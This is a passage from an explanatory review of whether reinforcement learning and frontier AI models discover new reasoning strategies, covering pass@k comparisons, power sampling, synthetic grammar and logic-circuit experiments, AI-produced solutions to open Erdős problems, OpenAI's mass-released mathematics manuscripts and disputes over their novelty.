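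Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had merely guessed. The base model solved 25 grade-school problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and 24 of these had at least one answer with sound reasoning. The figures for the RL-trained model were 25 and 23. Among the hardest AIME problems, they found sound reasoning for five of the six that they could judge clearly, so the base model's late lead does not come mainly from guessing.

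The researchers also drew a stronger conclusion, that the reasoning paths of RL-trained models already exist in the base model. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

The RL-trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, comparable to that of the answers the base model was most likely to write. But this test used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. A single token with a one-in-a-million probability would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4% if the other tokens' probabilities stayed the same.

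Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the success rate at every k. Their method can therefore detect an expansion in what a model can solve. The stronger model supplied the strategies, so this expansion is not evidence that the trained model invented them.

### Counting problems gained and lost

*ProRL* (2025), which shares four authors with *The Invisible Leash*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion. It reported that a model trained with RL for much longer than usual could learn to solve problems that its base model failed even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces this evidence to puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection on which the base model did poorly.

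Wu and colleagues tested two released ProRL models against their base model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Instead of comparing only total scores, they recorded for each question which of the two models had found a correct answer. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question, depending on the benchmark. For the second ProRL model, the result over 3,404 questions was:

| Which model solved the question at least once | Questions |
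|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the RL-trained model | 48 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

RL had clearly made many answers easier to find. On one graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model solved 96% of the problems with one attempt and the base model solved 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the same RL-trained model solved 28% with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, 40% to 30%. On three other tasks, including the Arc-1D puzzles that Cai and colleagues used, the RL-trained model kept its lead at the largest number of samples tried.

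The 48 gains can't all count as new abilities. Two runs of the same model would solve slightly different sets of questions, because a rare success can appear in one run and not the other. Chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so the excess of losses is good evidence that this training narrowed what the model could solve. The lasting leads on whole tasks are better evidence for ProRL's claim than the 48 gains.

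Other researchers have credited *The Invisible Leash* with a stricter argument, that RL on a model's own answers can't reward what the model never samples. Sun and colleagues cite the paper under an earlier subtitle, in which RL "may not escape its origin". The current subtitle reads "may or may not". The argument is correct for any one training step, but it doesn't show what happens over thousands of steps, because each step changes what the model is likely to sample next. An answer that was very rare at the start can become common enough to earn a reward later.

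The loss of coverage may also come from the usual training methods rather than from RL itself. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for answers whose internal representations differed from those of other answers in the same batch. They report that models trained this way no longer scored below the base model at large k. On AIME 2024, these models matched with 80 samples the score that standard RL reached with 256.

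### Better answers without training

If RL mainly makes a model's existing good answers more likely, a better way of choosing among those answers should achieve much the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. They raised the probability $p$ of each complete answer to a power,

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha = 4$, which shifts the model towards answers that it already considers likely.

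Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, a common setting that makes the model favour its more probable tokens at each step. Suppose one possible answer starts with A and has probability 0.4, while two start with B and have probability 0.3 each. Lowering the temperature reweights only the next token's probabilities, which are 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. With $\alpha = 4$, the model then chooses B about 84% of the time. Power sampling reweights whole answers, so with the same $\alpha$ it produces an answer starting with A about 61% of the time, because the single most probable answer starts with A.

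There are too many possible answers to list, so the method writes a draft, rewrites it from a random point, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the change. On typical mathematics problems this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a single final answer. The RL version had trained on mathematics problems like those in MATH-500, while HumanEval tests programming.

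| Model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | RL | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
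| | RL | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

The Qwen model evidently already had much of the ability that RL seemed to add. Most of its improvement on MATH-500 came from low temperature alone, which suggests that ordinary sampling makes a base model look weaker than it is. We can learn less about RL in general from the Phi results, because that training run barely improved the model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

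Power sampling did not match RL on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL. On AIME 2024, the score stayed at about 10% with power sampling but reached 23.1% after RL. Their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which left less room for improvement. Power sampling also produced more long answers that never reached a conclusion. Still, the comparison is good evidence that RL did more for this model than favour the answers it was already most likely to give.

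### The few decisions that RL changes

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where RL had made a difference. They ran the base model and its RL-trained version side by side and compared the two models' most probable next tokens at every step. When these matched, the base model continued as usual. When they differed, the RL-trained model's token was used. They tested this combination on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

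| Model or combination | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 61.6% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| Base model with RL's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 67.5% |

(The last column comes from a separate, larger run.) Using the RL-trained model for only about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of its gain.

Part of the gain came from the opening word. The RL-trained model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Imitating other verbal habits did not work. For example, the RL-trained model wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, but inserting the word at set places cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words. The benefit therefore depended on choosing suitable tokens at particular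 points, which no rule the researchers tried could reproduce.

A change to 4% of the tokens can amount to a new strategy. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices, and a single token can change the rest of a solution. In the Countdown problem with the target 16, the wrong move 22 − 11 and the right move 22 ÷ 11 differ by one symbol. An answer can also be extremely rare even if each choice in it is plausible. If the base model had a probability of one half of making the right choice at each of 20 independent points, it would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts.

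Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that RL creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model. The results don't rule this out either, because nobody outside Qwen's developer can check which methods were in the model's training data.

### A puzzle family that went from 0% to 100%

Sun and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by writing puzzles in a programming language they invented. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes tasks based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. One kind of machine removes the first symbol and sends the robot down a path that depends on that symbol's colour, and another adds a symbol to the end. The solver has to write code for a factory that accepts the right robots and rejects the others.

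One family has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. In each puzzle, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none at pass@128. If all 100 test puzzles received 128 attempts, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below about one in 4,000.

The RL method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none is above average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Each training step used 768 answers, so even at one success in 4,000, a correct factory would appear only about once in five steps. The researchers addressed this problem by changing the reward partway through training.

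| Training | Reward for a factory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One reward throughout | 1 if it passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Partial credit throughout | The share of tests it passes | Early progress, then a stall after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions |
| Partial credit, then all or nothing | The share of tests at first, then 1 or 0 | Under 1% complete solutions for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

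The model trained with both rewards solved every test puzzle. The partial credit didn't include any solutions or hints about the method. It gave higher scores to the better failed factories, and that was enough to make complete solutions appear occasionally. The second reward could then strengthen those solutions. It was necessary because a factory can pass most of the tests without using the right method.

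Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, depending on how the puzzles were related. After some basic training, the model mastered the family if it had practised recognizing repeated colour patterns, but failed if it had instead practised reading the colours as binary numbers, although the two kinds of practice were about equally difficult. On a harder family, the model found no complete solutions even with partial credit.

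This is strong evidence that RL can turn a practically useless success rate into a perfect one, but weaker evidence that the model learned a new strategy. Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles require reasoning unlike conventional programming, and the language was certainly new to the model. But a factory can find a sequence on a tape by tracking how much of it has appeared so far. Computer science courses teach this method as finite automata, and Sun and colleagues note the resemblance. Qwen had very probably read about the method, so its real achievement may have been learning to express a familiar idea with unfamiliar machines rather than finding a new strategy.

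### A grammar with a complete record of the training data

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed the doubt about earlier reading by training a network from scratch on data they had generated. The data come from a made-up grammar of 20 letters, in which each letter can expand into one or more short strings. No two expansions are the same, so a string always contracts back to a single letter. Three of the rules are

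$$a \to qs, \qquad q \to nd, \qquad s \to iq.$$

A solver can reduce *ndiq* to one letter by contracting *nd* to *q*, which gives *qiq*, then *iq* to *s*, which gives *qs*, and finally *qs* to *a*.

The researchers first trained the network by next-token prediction on long chains of random steps with no goal, each step expanding or contracting one string. They then used RL to train it to contract a word all the way to a target letter. The network earned a reward if its steps were in the right format, followed from one another and ended at the target. The reward did not depend on whether each step obeyed the grammar, though the researchers could check this afterwards.

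The network could write at most 256 tokens. The ordinary solution fits within that limit on level 1, but exceeds it by one step on level 2, two steps on level 3, and so on up to level 5. RL used only levels 1 to 3. The table shows how often the network solved the 16 problems at each level before RL.

| Level | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
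| 3 | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After RL, the network solved problems on levels 4 and 5 with only 16 attempts by taking shortcuts, although the pretraining data contained only single steps. Some shortcuts merged successive contractions, for example by turning *nds* straight into *a* instead of going through *qs*. Others made two separate contractions at once, for example by turning *ndiq* into *qs*.

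The network developed shortcuts late in training. For about the first 5,000 rounds, it mostly became better at ordinary contractions. Merged contractions then became more common and overtook ordinary ones at around 12,500 rounds. Simultaneous contractions came later still. By the end, the network had used most of its merged contractions before, so it had built up a set of reliable shortcuts rather than finding them by chance on each problem.

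The output limit partly caused the zero scores before RL. The network knew every rule it needed, and with more room it might have solved many of the harder problems by ordinary steps. RL therefore taught it to solve the problems in less space, not to solve a kind of problem it had no means of solving. The four problems it solved on levels 2 and 3 before RL probably also involved some kind of shortcut, valid or not, since the ordinary solutions didn't fit. So shortcuts in general may have been rare before RL rather than absent.

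### Learning from failures as well as successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, using the same problems and the same reward for both. Rejection fine-tuning discards a model's failed answers and trains it to imitate the successful ones. It improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, while RL kept improving the model, especially on the hardest levels.

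Exploring more wasn't what gave RL its advantage. The network trained by imitation also tried many shortcuts, but a large share of them broke the rules of the grammar. A successful answer can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and a model that imitates the whole answer learns that step too. GRPO also takes the failures into account. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers to a problem succeed, and a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Training then pushes the use of that step up or down according to the sign of

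$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If two of four answers succeed, and a bad shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, whereas imitation makes it more likely. (The formula leaves out several details of the actual training, so it explains the direction of the effect and not its size.)

Rejection fine-tuning is next-token prediction on answers that have passed a test, so this comparison connects the RL studies to the kind of training that Shah and colleagues examined. Rejection fine-tuning produced some valid shortcuts that were not in the original data. Next-token prediction can therefore help a model go beyond its first training set if the model generates new examples and something selects the good ones. Neither Shah and colleagues' Sudoku network nor the solutions-only Countdown model trained on its own answers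 in this way, although the Countdown model solved some problems that its teacher had probably missed.

### Practice with consecutive steps

The network developed shortcuts during RL only if the first stage of training had prepared it to. The researchers varied how strongly the random chains favoured contractions over expansions. With a weak preference, the network never reliably developed shortcuts during RL. With a stronger one, it developed them earlier and used them more.

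A stronger preference for contractions, though, makes them both more common in the data and more likely to come one after another. To separate these effects, the researchers made another dataset with about as many contractions as one of the successful ones but fewer in immediate succession. A network trained on it did about as badly as one trained with no preference for contractions. The improvement therefore came from practice with several contractions in a row rather than from practice with contractions in general.

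This clarifies what RL had to work with. Whenever *nds*, *qs* and *a* follow one another in the training data, the beginning and end of the future shortcut appear close together. The network can then produce the shortcut by leaving out the line in between. A network whose training data rarely included two contractions in a row has few such pairs to merge.

### Shortcuts in logic circuits

In the grammar, every shortcut is a fixed string of letters, so the network could have memorized each one separately. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and logic circuits, in which variable names change from problem to problem. The model had to simplify a circuit one operation at a time within 128 tokens. The researchers replaced the names of the operations with meaningless symbols, taught the model what the symbols meant through single-step examples, and then applied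 RL with a reward for the final answer.

Before RL, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose ordinary solution fits within the limit, but few of the others, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with only 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 on the four harder levels. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut. The table lists the shortcuts and how often the model applied them correctly where they were relevant. X and Y can stand for any part of a circuit.

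| Shortcut | Did RL require it? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false, and "X or (Y xor Y)" always has the same value as X. No example had demonstrated this third shortcut, and RL had not required it, but the model used it correctly in seven of nine cases. It had evidently learned a more general rule than the two fixed patterns, which is that it could remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model never applied the fourth shortcut, which depends on a different idea.

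Seven successes are few, and Qwen's training data surely included Boolean logic. The meaningless symbols made that knowledge harder to use but couldn't remove it. The fourth shortcut is a standard law called absorption, so Qwen's failure to use it is some evidence against simple recall. A model that had recognized the symbols and recalled the textbook laws should have used absorption at least once.

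### Does combining known steps count as invention?

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models learn new skills in RL by composing old ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues agree that this happens, but object that the experiment started from a large pretrained model, which may already have learned how to combine skills. They intended their grammar to rule out that possibility.

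A merged contraction meets the literal definition of a new strategy, since it was neither in the network's training data nor supplied by the researchers. It is also useful in the same way as a mathematical lemma, which can be applied again without repeating its proof. Much human ingenuity consists of combining familiar steps, and it would be odd to require more of a machine. If a combination is so rare that a model would never find it in practice, training the model to use it reliably does more than make it use a strategy it already had more often.

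But every shortcut in the grammar can be written out as ordinary steps, so a solver without shortcuts can reach the same answers given enough room. The chameleon puzzle is different, because no combination of individual meetings can prove that the chameleons will never all be the same colour. The proof needs a new quantity, the remainder after division by 3.

In some of the DELTA experiments, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. The trained model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had learned separately, such as handling gravity and a moving container, up from almost none. But it still solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively different behaviour, such as a ball repeating the same path forever from a special starting position. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the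 need to discover new invariants, which are quantities or patterns that stay the same throughout.

That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because an accurate general simulation should also handle a repeating path, and numerical errors could have caused the failures. The training problems also didn't specifically reward finding invariants. The result is good evidence that learning to simulate ordinary cases doesn't produce such ideas as a by-product, but it doesn't show whether a model could find one if its reward depended on it.

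## Reported discoveries in mathematics and science

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a network on an invented grammar and knew everything in its training data, but the shortcuts it could find were small. New ideas in research mathematics can be far more substantial, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Open problems partly address this, because a model can't have copied the full solution to a problem nobody has solved.

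A model that produces a new result may still have copied the method. Someone who multiplies two 50-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before gets a new result using a method from primary school. The method can also be new when the result is not, as in a new proof of Pythagoras's theorem. The claim that a model found a new strategy is about its method, but most reported discoveries establish only that the result is new.

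Sometimes a reported discovery isn't new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website cataloguing these problems, replied that he had listed them as open because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers.

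### Fifty strategies missing from the reference solutions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for new methods of solving problems with known answers. They took 80 problems from the AMC and AIME competitions and collected the solutions that people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They sorted the solutions into 217 families, grouping those that shared a decisive step and ignoring differences in algebra or wording.

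One problem asks how many different towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. In one family of solutions, the solver puts the leftover cube on top. Every tower then corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is

$$\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!} = 1260.$$

In the other family, the solver counts separately for each possible colour of the leftover cube, then adds 280, 420 and 560. GPT-5.4 instead started with all 3⁸ = 6,561 colour sequences and subtracted those that use too many cubes of some colour. The study assigned this to the second family, but another mathematician might have called it a third strategy, so any count of new strategies depends on how such cases are classified.

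The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to solve each problem once in the ordinary way and once with as many distinct strategies as they could. With the ordinary prompt, every model got at least 95% of the answers right. When asked for multiple strategies, Gemini produced 184 distinct valid ones, DeepSeek 152, GPT 151 and Claude 110, compared with 217 in the human set. Together, the models produced 50 valid strategies that matched none of the reference families.

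Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemini, did most of the matching by comparing each of 924 solutions with the reference families. A solution that fitted none of the families counted as novel if it was valid and gave the right answer. People settled the 184 cases on which the models disagreed and checked samples of those on which they agreed. The human checkers accepted nearly all the validity judgements but only about 85% of the family labels. The 50 strategies are therefore very probably sound, but it is less certain that all of them differ from the reference solutions.

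Comparing solutions with the reference set would be a weak test of novelty even if the matching were perfect. The set contains only solutions that people posted on one website, and the researchers deliberately included problems with a single posted solution, where any other textbook approach would count as novel. They also defined strategies separately for each problem, so a method that students routinely use on other problems can count as new. The models were almost certainly trained on far more competition mathematics than these solutions, and the companies have not released the training data.

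### Sixty-eight open problems with a fixed budget

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test on unsolved problems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. He chose 68. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

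GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved a third problem in the same run, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the spending limit. The researchers had set that limit using a cheaper model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems failed.

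The score of two may understate the model's mathematical ability, because a correct argument doesn't count unless the model can express it in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of a different Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026 took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The disproof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized.

The results are clearly new. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI. None of the models tested had training data recent enough to include any of these solutions.

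### How Astra solved five of them

Adamczewski and Bloom summarize the methods in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Four of the five problems need only a few definitions. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between them, called edges. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A tree is a connected graph without loops.

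| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n positive whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | Linear algebra, using a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero |
| 74 | If deleting very few edges makes any finite part of a graph bipartite, can the whole graph still need infinitely many colours? | No, three are enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the part | Elementary induction that removes short odd cycles and then rebuilds the colouring |
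| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers? | At least on the order of √n, where the old bound was log n | Three short, elementary proofs, which give bounds of different strength |
| 548 | How many edges force a graph with n vertices to contain every tree with k vertices? | Any number above (k − 2)n/2 | A short counting argument |
| 571 | A graph with n vertices that avoids a given bipartite graph can have only so many edges. Can this limit grow like n^α for every fraction α from 1 up to, but not including, 2? | Yes | The most difficult of the five, with an unclear relation to earlier work |

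In problem 1, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the required property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. The best earlier construction brought the largest number down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the factor 0.22 can be replaced by one as small as one likes.

The proof for problem 548 is short enough to outline. Take a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, and write the vertices in some order $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Count every combination of an order and a position $j$ for which an edge joins $v_1$ to $v_j$. Either end of an edge can come first, and the other vertices can then follow in any of $(n-1)!$ orders, so the total is $2m(n-1)!$. Now choose a tree with $k$ vertices. By induction, the same total is at most

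$$C + (k-2)\,n!,$$

where $C$ counts the combinations in which the vertices up to position $j$ contain a copy of the tree rooted at $v_1$. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, $C$ is zero. Then $2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!$, which simplifies to

$$m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}.$$

A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree. For example, more than $n$ edges are enough for trees with four vertices.

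Mathematicians had worked on this conjecture since 1962, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. But its methods, counting the same objects in two ways and induction, are among the most familiar in combinatorics. The choice of what to count may be new. It could qualify as a new strategy if it also helps with other problems, or it could be a very clever use of an old one.

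Bloom chose the 68 problems expecting that a solution to any of them would probably contain important new ideas. He and Adamczewski warn that a famous problem can turn out to need only a small change to existing methods, and that experts may need a long time to tell which kind of solution they have. They call their summaries placeholders until mathematicians have properly digested the proofs, and do not identify any of the five methods as a new technique.

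On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. This is modest evidence against copying, because a model that had recalled one overlooked proof would more likely have repeated it. However, distinct arguments can all use known techniques. Astra's two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

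Referees can assess novelty more directly. First Proof, a project described in the same paper, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In its second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions by four AI systems for correctness and novelty, without knowing which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Each submission had two or three referees, which would be very hard to arrange for hundreds of long papers at once.

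### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as new results on open problems. The company grouped them into 372 families, since one problem can have several related papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. They also classify 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples. A model can sometimes find a counterexample by using an ordinary program to search many candidates, so these results may give less evidence of a new method than a general proof would.

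Accounts differ on how many of the results have complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues put the figure at 42%, or about 156, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 127, or 34%. The two sources may have counted differently, or OpenAI may have added proofs between counts. By either figure, more than half of the results lacked a complete Lean proof.

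A Lean check guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the problem mathematicians were asking about. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done this for these results.

An earlier OpenAI result shows another way that code and paper can differ. In September, the company announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen believes that the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Even if both proofs are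 right, the mismatch matters for judging novelty, because an expert who looks for a new idea in the paper is not examining the argument that the computer verified.

Independent review of the October manuscripts has been partial and mostly informal. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven notable and found only one with a formal verification. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT told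 Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Several mathematicians praised the results. One manuscript claims progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era. But Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

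None of these judgements identifies a new technique. Kontorovich praised what the model proved, and Bauerschmidt criticised how it wrote. Poor writing also makes it harder to tell whether a proof's central idea is new. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

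After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that companies using open problems to test their models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. Their argument is about how the companies work and does not settle whether a particular proof contains a new technique.

### Ideas that people may have supplied

The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute about where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, according to Information Age. OpenAI denies this. The Hindustan Times article that quotes Kontorovich reports a more cautious claim, that the model may have drawn on an academic's unpublished work.

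The finished proof can't show whether the model worked out the central idea alone or received it from other people's notes. The proof could contain a new strategy only if the model worked out the idea alone. Only a record of the model's inputs could distinguish these cases, and it would have to cover the training data, the prompts and any documents the model could open. A search of published papers would miss unpublished notes.

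The October release includes few records of how the model produced its results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that all but a few of the results came from one fixed procedure. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, along with condensed summaries of the model's reasoning. A single prompt can still contain a decisive hint, such as the name of a theorem from another field. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

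### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Hidden inputs were much less of a problem in a chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a game-playing program that is not a language model. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without seeing any human games, so it can't have copied a strategy from one.

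The researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept a pattern as a candidate concept only if another network could learn it from examples and AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did. They then gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions. All four did better than before the teaching.

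The study had four players and no untaught control group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The comparison with human games also doesn't rule out that some player had used an idea before. Still, this is a stronger test of novelty than a list of solved problems, because the researchers isolated the concept and checked whether people could use it in positions they hadn't seen.

The closest parallel in the mathematical cases is Bloom's work on problem 1. While trying to understand Astra's proof, he recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found the lattice version more natural. If someone used it to solve a different problem, that would be good evidence that the proof contains a reusable strategy. They would still need to check whether the strategy was already in the literature.

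### Successes without the failures

Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that "successes are announced and failures are not". In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described its results as a selection. A system that solves 1% of its problems will produce about 40 solutions if it is given 4,000. Someone who sees only those 40 can't distinguish it from a system that solves every problem.

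OpenAI did disclose a total for the October release, about 4,000 problems. The 372 results are 9% of that total, and the fully solved problems are about 6%. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, and Sutherland has called on the company to publish them.

A model's failures could be as informative as its successes about whether it finds new strategies. Before seeing any results, experts could sort the problems into those that known methods might solve and those that seem to need a new idea. If the model solved many of the first kind and almost none of the second, its successes would probably be skilled combinations of known methods. If it did about equally well on both, either it had found new ideas or the experts had underestimated the known methods, and they could read the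 proofs to find out which. Bloom's list includes every problem, solved or not, but he chose all 68 for their difficulty, so it lacks the easier group needed for this comparison.

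## What a study of new strategies would need to show

Researchers who look for new strategies usually infer them from something else, such as the share of problems a model solves after training. That inference depends on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems that a familiar method solves, then tested it on similar-looking problems meant to require a different one. The score rose by ten percentage points in one problem family, but when they read the model's answers, they found that it was still using the familiar method, which happened to work on some of the simpler test problems.

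In another family, on the ranks of matrices, the model got about 70% of the test problems right before any training, so most of them can't have required a method it lacked.

### Degrees of novelty

OMEGA sorts its problems into three levels, adapted from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's three types of creativity: exploring an existing way of thinking, combining familiar ideas, and changing the way of thinking itself.

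| Level | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular dodecagon |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
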